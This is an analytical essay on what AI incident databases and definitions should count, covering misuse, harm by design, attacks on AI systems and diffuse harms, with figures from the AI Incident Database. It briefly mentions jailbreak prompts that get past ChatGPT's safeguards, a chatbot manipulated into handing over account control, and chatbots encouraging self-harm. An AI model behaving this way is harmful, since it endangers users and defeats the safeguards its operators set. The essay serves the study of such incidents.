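# Should AI incident tracking count deliberate misuse and systemic harms, or only malfunctions?

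## What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. Volunteers and researchers collect such events in public databases, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published definitions of them. A few laws also require companies to report some of them. These databases, definitions and laws differ on what counts as an incident. Few people would object to counting a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. People disagree about whether to count a criminal's use of a working AI tool to do harm, or harm that builds up across thousands of people with no single identifiable moment.

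Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a definition affects which events people monitor, report and investigate, and that once a legislature adopts it, it also determines who has which obligations to whom.

### Why people record incidents, and where the word came from

AI incident tracking is modeled on aviation, where investigators study the human and technical factors in crashes and near-crashes and file the results in a shared database. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the founding paper of the AI Incident Database, McGregor (2020) credits this practice with part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add nuclear power, drug safety and healthcare to the fields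 that became safer this way. The hope is that tracking incidents will make AI safer too. For example, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children could look up the time YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos and write requirements that make a repeat less likely.

In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them first. The founders of the AI database borrowed the word "incident" from aviation but use it for both actual harm and close calls.

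McGregor explained the choice of name in a talk at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop in May 2026. According to the slides (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), the project began in 2018 as a spreadsheet that needed a name, and "incidents" was the term left after the others were ruled out. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" were unsuitable because they leave out intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" do not name events, and "misuse", "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific.

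The history was probably a little less neat than this account suggests. The 2020 paper describes incidents as "intelligent system failures experienced in the real world", and the cases it discusses are failures, not crimes. The word "incident" could include intended harm from the start, but the database's early rationale was learning from mistakes, and people who favour a narrow count appeal to the same rationale.

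### Intent and event

Disputes about scope tend to confuse whether anyone intended the harm with whether anyone can trace it to a specific event. The two questions are independent, and the AI Incident Database holds records for all four combinations of answers.

| | A specific event | No single event |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone intended the harm** | A deepfake targets Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, in a Russian disinformation campaign | Russia reportedly uses AI in long-running campaigns to erode Western support for Ukraine |
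| **Nobody intended the harm** | Translation software turns a user's "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrest the user | YouTube's recommendations reportedly push election-fraud content towards the viewers who most doubt the result |

The YouTube case is the hardest of the four to classify. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, could not say whether the recommendations had directly harmed any individual viewer. They saw a danger to society if polarised political debate is considered a harm in itself.

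A rule that counts only malfunctions does not divide cases the way either question does. A malfunction is a system not performing as intended, or not as its provider stated. The rule excludes the Zelenska deepfake because the software that made it presumably worked. It may well exclude the YouTube case too, because recommending what people will watch could be what the company built the system to do. But it includes a faulty system whose errors harm thousands of people slightly, even if nobody can identify a specific event. Someone who wants to exclude deliberate misuse therefore needs a separate reason to exclude diffuse harm, and vice versa.

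Researchers can separate these questions in practice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, records misuse in one field and, in another, whether the harm first arose in the system's own outputs, in people's interactions with it, or in wider systems such as labour markets and institutions. These fields do not exactly match intent and event. For example, a careless user can use a product for something other than its intended purpose without meaning any harm. But the coding scheme allows researchers to record that someone misused a system without having to assign the harm to a particular origin.

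### The AI Incident Database's five questions

The database defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". The word "alleged" is there because the editors record public claims and do not rule on whether they are true. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, whose second version appeared on 1 October 2026, turn the definition into five questions for an editor to answer:

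1. Is there a specific event? A discrete occurrence will do, and so will a traceable series. A general risk, a trend or a criticism will not.
2. Is an AI system identifiable? The exact model may remain unknown, but a source has to establish that AI was involved.
3. Is the system causally implicated? AI must have helped to produce the harm.
4. Is there harm, or credible near harm? The consequence has to be more serious than everyday annoyance.
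5. Is the evidence good enough? One source or more has to bear out the core of the story.

Intent is not on the list. By default, the editors include documented harm whether it was "accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced", though they are fairly strict about the event itself. Atherton and McGregor describe misuse, failure and security as three ways of looking at an incident, but an editor does not have to choose between them, and none of them determines whether a case is included.

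A "but-for" test determines whether an AI system is implicated in a harm. The system is not implicated if this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission, or the authority someone had delegated to it. An implicated system does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. If a company gathers employee data for an AI project and then exposes it through badly set access controls, the exposure falls outside the database because AI had nothing to do with how the data got out.

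The test can be hard to apply. Paeth and colleagues note that it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which sometimes no one can know. In misuse cases, the result depends heavily on how strictly an editor reads "in much the same way". A forger with ordinary photo-editing software might have produced a similar fake picture, only more slowly and perhaps less convincingly. Careful editors could disagree about whether that counts as the same harm.

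An event counts as near harm only if the system helped set off a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system stopped it. A robot moving dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power is near harm, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually is not, because a built-in safeguard worked. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, also includes events that only potentially cause harm. Even thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline do not amount to an incident unless the outage had a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care.

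Reports that describe no specific event can still enter the database as an "issue", meaning a harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), two years after the database launched, when a backlog of rejected reports had built up. Their main example was facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors had at least nine reports about it and were holding them until they learned of a specific misidentification, which would count as an event.

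The editors could instead have treated the system's presence as an infringement of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, even without a misidentification. But that would have made the but-for test hard to apply, because Palestinians might also argue that the checkpoint's human operators would keep imposing the same harms without the cameras. The "issue" label let the editors keep track of the reports without settling these questions. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it also means that they left a system already in use on real people out of the incident count because there was no known event.

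### The OECD's definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote the OECD's definitions after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

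- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A serious AI incident is defined in the same way, except that the harm must be a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The wording follows the draft EU AI Act, which uses "serious incident" for the events that companies must report. An AI hazard is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of a system "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

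The phrase "development, use or malfunction" brings deliberate misuse within the definition. A definition limited to malfunction would exclude a criminal's use of a tool that works correctly. Perset and Aranda explain that "use" includes uses outside a system's intended purposes, and misuse whether "intentional or unintentional". "Development" covers harm that occurs before a system is widely deployed. Their example is a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material.

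The OECD's wording on events is looser than the database's. A "circumstance" need not happen at a single moment, and Perset and Aranda say they included "series of events" partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one. They also list society among the things an incident can harm. A reader could take "circumstance" to cover the YouTube case above, but another could object that a circumstance still has to lead to an identifiable harm.

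The two schemes clearly differ on near misses, which the OECD classifies as hazards and the database counts as incidents. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they would bring the database's "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue" and still counts near harm as an incident. Renaming the category would not remove the difference, since a case where a worker stops a robot in time would still be an incident in the database and a hazard under the OECD's scheme.

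Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address and what counts as serious, so the OECD's broad definitions are not a recommendation that governments demand reports on everything. A country could adopt every definition and still require companies to report only malfunctions.

### The product-safety tradition

Product regulators define incidents by what went wrong with the product. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, in a passage that the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* quotes for comparison, says that an "incident" has occurred when a device already on the market malfunctions, or when its properties or performance get worse. The definition also covers other shortcomings of the device or of what comes with it: inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side-effects, and use errors caused by the device's ergonomic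 features.

Under MDCG's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), guidance from a group of EU member-state representatives, a manufacturer should first establish whether a complaint concerns an issue with the device at all. A device malfunctions when it falls short of the performance its manufacturer intended even though the user followed the instructions, as when a software error gives a patient the wrong dose. Deliberately using a device against its intended purpose is "abnormal use". According to a summary by the consultancy Casus Consulting, the manufacturer documents such use and handles it within its own quality system.

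In other respects the medical-device rules are broad. A serious incident includes one that might have led to a death, so manufacturers must report near misses that the OECD would call hazards. The link between device and harm need only be reasonably possible. Harm can also be indirect, such as a delay in treatment after a doctor relied on a faulty reading. The rules also cover some malicious acts, since MDCG lists a cyberattack related to life-supporting devices as an example of a serious public health threat. But that is an attack on the device, which differs from using a working device to hurt someone else.

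The approach suits medical devices because each has a stated purpose against which to measure failure, but it is less clear that it suits AI. McGregor observed in 2020 that aviation has a well-defined operating context, whereas people can apply intelligent systems in any context. A general-purpose chatbot has a less definite purpose than an infusion pump. The Commission's draft guidance measures an AI malfunction partly against the performance that the provider states in its technical documentation. If a provider promises little, fewer of its system's failures count as malfunctions, even if they cause harm.

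Three cases help compare these definitions. An AI system misreads a medical image, leading a physician to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. A fraudster clones a person's voice and uses it to persuade a relative to send money. A recruitment system rejects well-qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining applicants.

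## Whether deliberate misuse belongs in the count

In the voice-cloning scam, the software does what its maker built it to do. It takes a recording of someone's speech and produces new speech in the same voice. The fraudster supplies the bad intention, the script and the phone call. Anyone who wants the scam in an incident database therefore has to explain what people could learn about AI from a record of it.

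### The case for counting misuse

The main argument for inclusion has three steps:

1. People record incidents in order to make similar ones less likely.
2. Choices about a system's design, and about who gets access to it, affect how easily people can misuse it.
3. Records of misuse therefore help developers and regulators make better choices.

Both sides generally accept the first step, which is the AI Incident Database's own rationale. The second is an empirical claim, and *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) study of the database's records, offers some evidence for it. Image generators have existed since about 2017, but incidents involving pornographic content surged when video generators and "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, became easier to get. Access seems to have mattered more than the invention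 of the technology, although press attention may explain part of the rise, since the database depends on journalism.

How people access a model also affects what its provider can do once misuse begins. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in outlets around the world. The operatives used ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs and can monitor. A company has less control over a model that people can download. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, warn that attackers who can modify a model's weights can switch off its safety training.

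The best objection to the second step, also from Hoffmann, is that safeguards against misuse often get in the way of ordinary use. A model usually cannot identify an email's purpose, so a guardrail that blocks phishing emails will probably block some innocent ones. If developers could prevent misuse only by making their products useless, they would gain little from records of it. But current safeguards seem far from that limit. In the Brennan Center tests that Ahmed reports, chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, yet most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

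The third step depends on what the records contain. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann found 48 in which she could not tell whether someone had misused an existing model or a developer had built one to do harm. A developer can do little with a report of "a cloned voice" that does not identify the product, though a bank might still use it to train staff. Hoffmann proposes mandatory reporting that collects details about the system, which would help only if the people reporting had those details.

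There is also a practical argument for counting misuse, since nobody may know whether the harm was deliberate when a report arrives. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum running from unforeseeable accidents, through negligence and recklessness, to obvious malice. Outsiders rarely see the internal decisions that would show where a case falls on it. FLARE-AI, a form described in MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, accepts flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents without asking the reporter to classify them first. Editors could accept everything and remove the misuse later, as a supporter of a narrow count might suggest, but the total would then depend on how many investigations had finished, and some never will.

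The last argument for counting misuse is that victims suffer whether the harm was deliberate or accidental. Their loss is a reason to care about a case, but only the AI system's part in it is a reason to record it as an AI incident. Atherton and McGregor include malicious harm by default, and it is true that someone who loses their savings is no better off because a criminal took them rather than a faulty banking system. But victims of fraud without AI suffer too, and nobody proposes adding them to an AI database.

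### The case against

One argument for excluding misuse is that it has a human culprit, whom the police and courts can already pursue. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*, expected that reporting rules might cover companies' products and services but not "adversarial actors or private individuals". Hoffmann notes that countermeasures can target a motivated attacker or user who can be identified, which could support such a limit.

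The criminal law has gaps, though. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) reports that 26 US states have laws on political deepfakes, which leaves nearly half without one. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, covers deepfake adverts by the National Republican Senatorial Committee and others, and notes that little regulation applies to them. Even where the law is clear, prosecutors may not be able to pursue foreign operatives. When a court convicts a fraudster, the developer still learns little about why its tool accepted a stolen recording.

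A second argument is that misuse and malfunction need different remedies. Hoffmann notes that testing can reduce a system's errors, while security measures are more useful against misuse and attacks. Similarly, when Paeth and colleagues analysed the database using a taxonomy of technical failures, it did not fit deepfakes, because the software had not failed. But remedies also differ among unintended harms. Better testing of a model does not stop human supervisors from trusting it too much, as Hoffmann notes, and few people would exclude supervision failures for that reason. Paeth and colleagues conclude only that researchers need not apply the failure taxonomy to cases like deepfakes.

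Critics can also argue that AI adds little to an old crime. Princeton University's *WIRED data*, a table of election deepfakes, lists non-AI ways to produce many of them, with prices. For example, a faked Barack Obama recording could be made by hiring a voice actor for an hour at $250. This is a good objection to some individual records. But the price of one recording is a poor guide to the cost of thousands, and a voice actor who can imitate Obama may never have heard a particular victim's grandson. The but-for test already lets editors judge this case by case, which seems better than assuming one answer for all misuse.

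Finally, a single total mixes malfunctions with misuse. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that adding different types of deepfakes together "may obscure more than it reveals". Labelling the records allows the two to be separated. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, classifies the AI Incident Database's records and shows trends in intentional misuse separately. Researchers can subtract labelled misuse from a broad count, but they can't recover it if it was never included. Still, the critics are right about headline figures, which often circulate without a breakdown. A rise in "AI incidents" could mean that systems are becoming less reliable or that criminals are using them more.

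### The verdict on the voice-cloning scam

Atherton and McGregor would count the deepfake scam, which they say can be misuse even if the tool worked as designed. They would also count an attempted scam, as near harm, if a bank employee stopped it just before the victim transferred the money and someone had documented the sequence of events.

A rule that counted only malfunctions could give the more careful of two companies the worse record. Suppose that both sell voice-cloning software. One checks that the speaker has consented, but a fraudster gets round the check. The other has no check, and a fraudster uses its software for an identical scam. The first scam would count because the product arguably failed to perform as the company stated, but the second would not because the product worked as designed.

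The argument that AI adds little is stronger. Relatives fell for impersonators before voice cloning existed, and some would send money to any distressed caller on a bad line. If the victim would have paid anyway, the clone made no difference and the scam fails the but-for test. An editor will seldom know for certain, but a victim's statement that they recognised the voice is reasonable evidence that the clone mattered.

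On balance, the scam belongs in the count, labelled as misuse, if there is good evidence that AI produced the voice and that the voice helped persuade the victim. Counting it does not mean blaming the software company. Atherton and McGregor stress that "implicated" does not imply that a developer broke the law or that its product had a defect. Whether the company should have to report the scam is a separate question, and EU law has its own concept for it, "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

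### When harm is the purpose

Suppose instead that a government buys a system designed to track members of an ethnic minority and uses it for that purpose. This is misuse in the broad sense of intentionally using AI to cause harm. But "misuse" usually suggests using a product for something other than its intended purpose, and here the government is using the system as designed.

Hoffmann reserves "misuse" for harm that goes against the developer's intentions. When the developer builds a system for a harmful task, she calls the result "harm by design". These are two of the six mechanisms she derived from the database's records, and an incident can involve more than one.

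| Mechanism | Who intends harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and usually the user | "Nudify" apps produce fake sexual images of real people |
| Misuse | The user | Members of the forum 4chan use ElevenLabs' software to put hateful words in celebrities' voices |
| Attack on an AI system | The attacker | People use crafted prompts to get past ChatGPT's safeguards and obtain instructions for crimes |
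| AI failure | Nobody | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculates home-care hours for people with disabilities |
| Failure of human oversight | Nobody | Reviewers uphold many cheating accusations from software that flagged 97% of English tests, and the UK cancels visas |
| Integration harm | Nobody | Starbucks' scheduling software works as intended but leaves staff with erratic shifts and incomes |

"Harm by design" is the better term for the tracking system to use because it holds the developer responsible as well as the user. Hoffmann separates it from misuse for this reason. Safeguards against misuse rely on a developer who wants to prevent it, whereas a product that is harmful by design may need to be banned. The criminal-law argument for exclusion is particularly weak here because the government that operates the system controls the police.

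A case in this category is not necessarily wrongful. Hoffmann includes military targeting systems, which armed forces may use lawfully against combatants. Listing them in a database records the harm without implying that it was wrongful.

Governments rarely announce a harmful purpose and are more likely to say that a system prevents terrorism or crime, and that any effect on a minority is incidental. Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, so such a system could be classified as integration harm. That rule is sensible for a researcher who cannot see internal documents, but it would be a bad basis for deciding what to count. If a database included only intentional harm, or only unintentional harm, a government's public explanation could determine whether its surveillance was recorded. If intent affects only the label, the case stays in the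 database and editors can correct a mistake later.

### Attacks and vulnerabilities

An attack on an AI system fits neither misuse nor malfunction very well. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a support chatbot that an attacker manipulates into handing over control of an account. The chatbot does something its provider did not want, as in a malfunction, but only because someone deliberately made it. Hoffmann adds that developers cannot always repair such weaknesses as they would ordinary software bugs. An effective patch may not exist, and a defence against one attack may not work against a similar one.

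Security researchers also separate a weakness from its exploitation. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which partly inspired the AI Incident Database, gives each known software vulnerability a standard identifier, whether or not anyone has used the vulnerability to cause harm. The AI Incident Database requires an event, so Atherton and McGregor would file a paper about a theoretical attack as an issue, and they normally keep proof-of-concept demonstrations out of the incident count. This matters especially for attacks, because Hoffmann found that most of the attacks in the database were experiments that had harmed nobody. In one, researchers showed they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer into oncoming traffic.

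Two security projects accept much of what the AI Incident Database leaves out. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers both attacks and unintentional failures. It distinguishes a "report", which documents one occurrence, from a "vulnerability", which is a recurring failure mode. Entries don't require that anyone was harmed, and recent additions include results from automated tools that probe language models for weaknesses. AVID has paused adding new vulnerabilities because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, so it files all new submissions as reports.

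MITRE, the organisation that runs the vulnerability programme, also maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of the methods people use to attack AI systems. Its case studies come from real attacks and realistic exercises. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new ones. A separate ATLAS scheme for sharing incidents is broader and covers "attacks or accidents" involving AI-enabled systems (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit a case, but only trusted contributors receive the anonymised data, so the public cannot use it to check a count.

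One ATLAS case shows how far the security view can differ from the AI Incident Database's. For seven months, attackers exploited a missing authorisation check in Ray, a piece of AI infrastructure software, to steal data and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Colter and colleagues give an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. This was a serious security incident, but it might well fail the but-for test, because the attackers wanted the computing power and no AI output or decision seems to have contributed to the harm. In the voice-cloning scam, by contrast, AI helped to deceive the victim but nobody attacked an AI system, so the case would fit ATLAS poorly unless the fraudster had bypassed a safeguard.

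Atherton and McGregor's three lenses (misuse, failure and security) allow for these overlaps. If a drafting tool invents citations and a lawyer files a brief containing them, the incident is only a failure. A criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing malware is both misusing it and exploiting a weakness in it. Hoffmann finds that attackers often break through a model's safeguards to misuse it. A database that included attacks but excluded misuse would have to split such cases in two.

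### A separate register for political deepfakes

A middle course is to record misuse in a separate database. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, introduced by Walker and colleagues, collects synthetic videos and images of prominent political figures, or about important political issues and events. It also includes "cheapfakes", made with simpler editing tools. Its researchers began collecting in June 2023, mainly from English-language news and social media about the United States, and have added cases from as early as 2017. At first they left out audio-only fakes to keep the work manageable.

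For each item, the researchers record who shared it, whom it targeted, how many people engaged with it and whether the sharer presented it as real. They also record its apparent goal, such as satire, education or damage to a reputation. They separate the harm a fake depicts from any harm it reportedly caused. For example, a fabricated image of an explosion at the Pentagon depicts violence, but the reported harm was a dip in the stock market.

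The database includes deepfakes whether or not they caused harm. Wack and colleagues analysed 70 of its deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election and classed only 11.6% as both realistic and negative. More than three-quarters were unrealistic, including images of politicians as superheroes or film villains. Atherton and McGregor would usually leave obvious parody out of the AI Incident Database, so adding the two databases' totals would be misleading.

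The project was still active in 2026. Schonauer (2026), in *In Focus*, cites a Guardian report that the Purdue University laboratory behind it had catalogued more than 1,000 English-language social media posts since the start of 2025. The AI Incident Database had collected a little over 1,200 incidents in the five years to October 2025. If its editors entered each political deepfake post as a separate incident, such posts could soon dominate the count.

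The AI Incident Database groups items from the same campaign into one incident. Its *Information manipulation actors* page lists at least 129 deepfakes from the run-up to South Korea's 2024 election as a single incident. Atherton and McGregor allow a separate record for an item that has, for example, its own victim or consequences, but they warn editors not to create one for every post.

The general database should probably keep one record per political deepfake campaign and link it to the specialist register, rather than leave these cases entirely to the specialists. Relying on the specialists would save editors time and give researchers more detailed coding, but the general database would then miss whatever the specialists miss. Walker and colleagues initially left out audio, yet 69% of the 133 cases in *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, from the German Marshall Fund's worldwide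 tracker of election deepfakes, used AI-generated audio. It would also be harder to notice when the same voice-cloning product was used in both an election hoax and a family scam. Walker and colleagues made linking the records easier by borrowing some of their categories from the AI Incident Database and CSET.

Neither kind of register can easily show how a political deepfake affected an election. Walker and colleagues point out that voters see many messages and counter-messages over time, and that researchers can rarely trace a change in opinion or a loss of trust to one fake.

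## Diffuse harms and what incident counts can show

A diffuse harm affects many people, or a whole institution, and is hard to trace to one event. A loss of trust in elections is one example. Discrimination by a biased recruitment system can be another. Each rejected applicant loses a chance at one job, usually without learning why, and the discrimination may become visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

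### Incidents and controversies in the AIAAIC Repository

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. It is now public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its current definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that causes or could cause harm through a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

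The word "sudden" seems to rule out most diffuse harm, which builds gradually, as when hiring software rejects a few more women every month. But the repository also takes "controversies", and AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, accepts both. The editors are especially interested in demonstrable harm, and in cases where real or perceived secrecy about a system seems to have contributed to a backlash. A public dispute over a hiring tool could therefore qualify before anyone had identified a rejected applicant. The form also covers algorithms and automation generally, so a submitter need not show that the software was AI.

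The form includes a question about when the incident or controversy happened or escalated. A diffuse harm can be dated this way only by the public reaction to it. If nobody complains about a hiring tool, there is no controversy to date, however many people the tool rejects.

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues reported in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) that the repository held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more media, legal, research and other reports. They wrote that its old categories had made it difficult to manage. After surveying about 50 people, including users of the repository, they and other volunteers drew up a replacement with nine main types of harm and 69 subtypes.

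Researchers value the AIAAIC repository for its size. However, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) finds that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database differ so much in structure and detail that their data is hard to combine across sectors and regions. In 2024 AIAAIC also restricted its data on impacts to premium members, which made its judgements about harm harder for outsiders to check.

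### The AI Incident Database's rule on aggregate harm

The AI Incident Database counts harms whether or not they were intended, but it is more restrictive about diffuse harms. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifying individual cases is an issue rather than an incident. A "statistical disparity without identifiable events" is also an issue until someone can identify the incidents behind it. Editors can record a continuing harm as an incident if it comes from a bounded deployment with traceable decisions. They date it from the first documented harm, even if a lawsuit brings it to light years later.

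The recruitment system could fall on either side of this line. If a source shows that a particular employer used it to reject a particular group of applicants, the case is an incident. Editors don't have to identify an individual woman who lost a job, because they can list the harmed party as "women job applicants". *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) uses the example of Amazon's recruiting tool, whose record in the database likewise refers to "female applicants" as a group.

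Suppose that researchers test recruitment software from across the industry and find that it gives women lower scores. Their finding would count as an issue rather than an incident, although it might imply far more lost jobs than any one employer's system would cause. That is odd if the aim is to measure harm, but it makes more sense if the aim is to collect cases that someone can investigate.

### Should diffuse harms count?

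The main argument for counting diffuse harms is that a record limited to events can miss the harms that affect the most people. Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which people in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, based on OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use.

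These numbers measure different things. Half of the 2025 records concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, whereas the estimate covers bad replies, many of which may have done no lasting damage. The estimate is also based on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would contain only a tiny share of the conversations with bad replies.

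Diffuse harms are also hard to notice. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect them, which leaves detection to the people affected. But a rejected applicant, for example, has little to report beyond the rejection.

The objection is that a diffuse harm has no clear date, boundary or unit, so nobody knows how many incidents to add. The chatbot study illustrates this well. Three of the 12 records for 2025 were composites, based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the companion platform Character.AI, an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. Mainly because of the OpenAI statement and the persona assessment, the researchers' estimate of the harms covered by all 12 records ran from 10,014 to 110,025. One record could thus represent a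 single death or tens of thousands of conversations. (Under a strict reading of the current guide, all three composites would probably be issues, so the editors' practice may have been looser than their rule.)

This is a good reason to keep diffuse harms out of the incident total, but not to ignore them. The database files them as issues, which preserves the reports without distorting the count. But an issue is supposed to be a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". A documented disparity in hiring has occurred and been detected, yet it goes into the same class as a paper about a theoretical attack. A separate label for harms that are already happening but cannot be divided into events would be more accurate.

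Another possible answer is to label incidents by kind of harm, using CSET's 2023 framework *Adding structure to AI Harm*. The AI Incident Database uses this framework for one of its sets of labels. It separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as some violations of rights. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen. Researchers can use these labels to select only the incidents with observable losses.

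However, distinguishing tangible from intangible harms does not solve the counting problem. Starbucks workers who lose income because of erratic scheduling suffer a tangible harm that is also diffuse. An applicant whom an employer rejects because of her gender may suffer an intangible harm in a single event on a known date. If a database excluded intangible harms, it could omit her case, and its editors would still have to decide how to count the harm to the workers.

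Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems for harms that are very common, or too private or diffuse for people to report. This seems the best approach. An incident record can show that an employer's system discriminated, but researchers need selection rates from many employers to learn how much hiring software discriminates in general.

### The count without misuse

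The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, provides two sets of labels that make it possible to recount the AI Incident Database's records. Its causal taxonomy has three parts:

- **Entity:** whether the main cause was a human, an AI system or something else.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

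The other set sorts risks into seven domains. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to apply both sets to the database's incidents. It also scores the severity of harm from 1 to 5, on a scale that MIT based on CSET's work. MIT reports that the model's classifications match the experts' consensus about as closely as two experts' classifications match each other, but advises treating patterns as indicative.

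In July 2026 the AI Incident Database displayed MIT labels for 988 incidents and gave counts for the five largest domains. If each incident has only one domain, the other two domains together account for the remaining 40.

| MIT domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
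| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | 40 | 4% |
| **Total** | **988** | **100%** |

Removing the misuse domain leaves 705 incidents, a fall of 29%. Removing the incidents labeled intentional instead leaves 572, a fall of 42%, since 416 are labeled intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 other. Counting only the domain for system failures would leave 261, but would exclude some faulty systems whose errors the model had classified as discrimination or misinformation.

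The domain label therefore doesn't show whether a harm was intended. At least 133 of the incidents marked intentional belong to domains other than misuse. The biased recruitment system would probably go under discrimination whether or not the employer wanted to exclude women. "Intentional" also doesn't always mean that a person misused a product. A human is the main cause in 281 incidents and "other" in eight, so the AI system must be the main cause in at least 127 of the intentional incidents. MIT's definition of intent allows for this because it includes systems that someone deliberately programmed to deceive or show bias.

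The misuse domain also includes harm by design, which Hoffmann could not always distinguish from misuse of existing models. Subtracting the whole domain avoids having to separate the two, but it removes incidents where developers built harmful products as well as those where users abused ordinary ones.

The labels do not cover every incident either. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the database at 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026. If the unlabelled incidents are mostly recent, and recent incidents involve more scams, misuse would make up a larger share of the whole database than of the 988 labelled incidents.

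The small number in the last row partly reflects the rule on aggregate harm, because the socioeconomic domain covers inequality, worse jobs and environmental damage, which rarely happen in a single event. It also reflects how incidents are labelled. In an earlier version of the database, with 721 incidents, Ledford found 57 that concerned AI's effects on workers, more than the 40 left for the two smallest domains combined two years later. Many work-related cases must therefore have labels that don't mention work. For example, an injury caused by a warehouse robot could count as a system failure.

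Removing misuse could change the trend even more than the total. The database displays these labels as running totals, without years, so they don't show whether this has happened, but a hypothetical example shows how it could. Suppose a database adds 100 incidents one year, 20 of them misuse, and 150 the next, 70 of them misuse. The yearly total rises by 50%, but the number of other incidents stays at 80, so the rise would not be evidence that AI systems had become less reliable.

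### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

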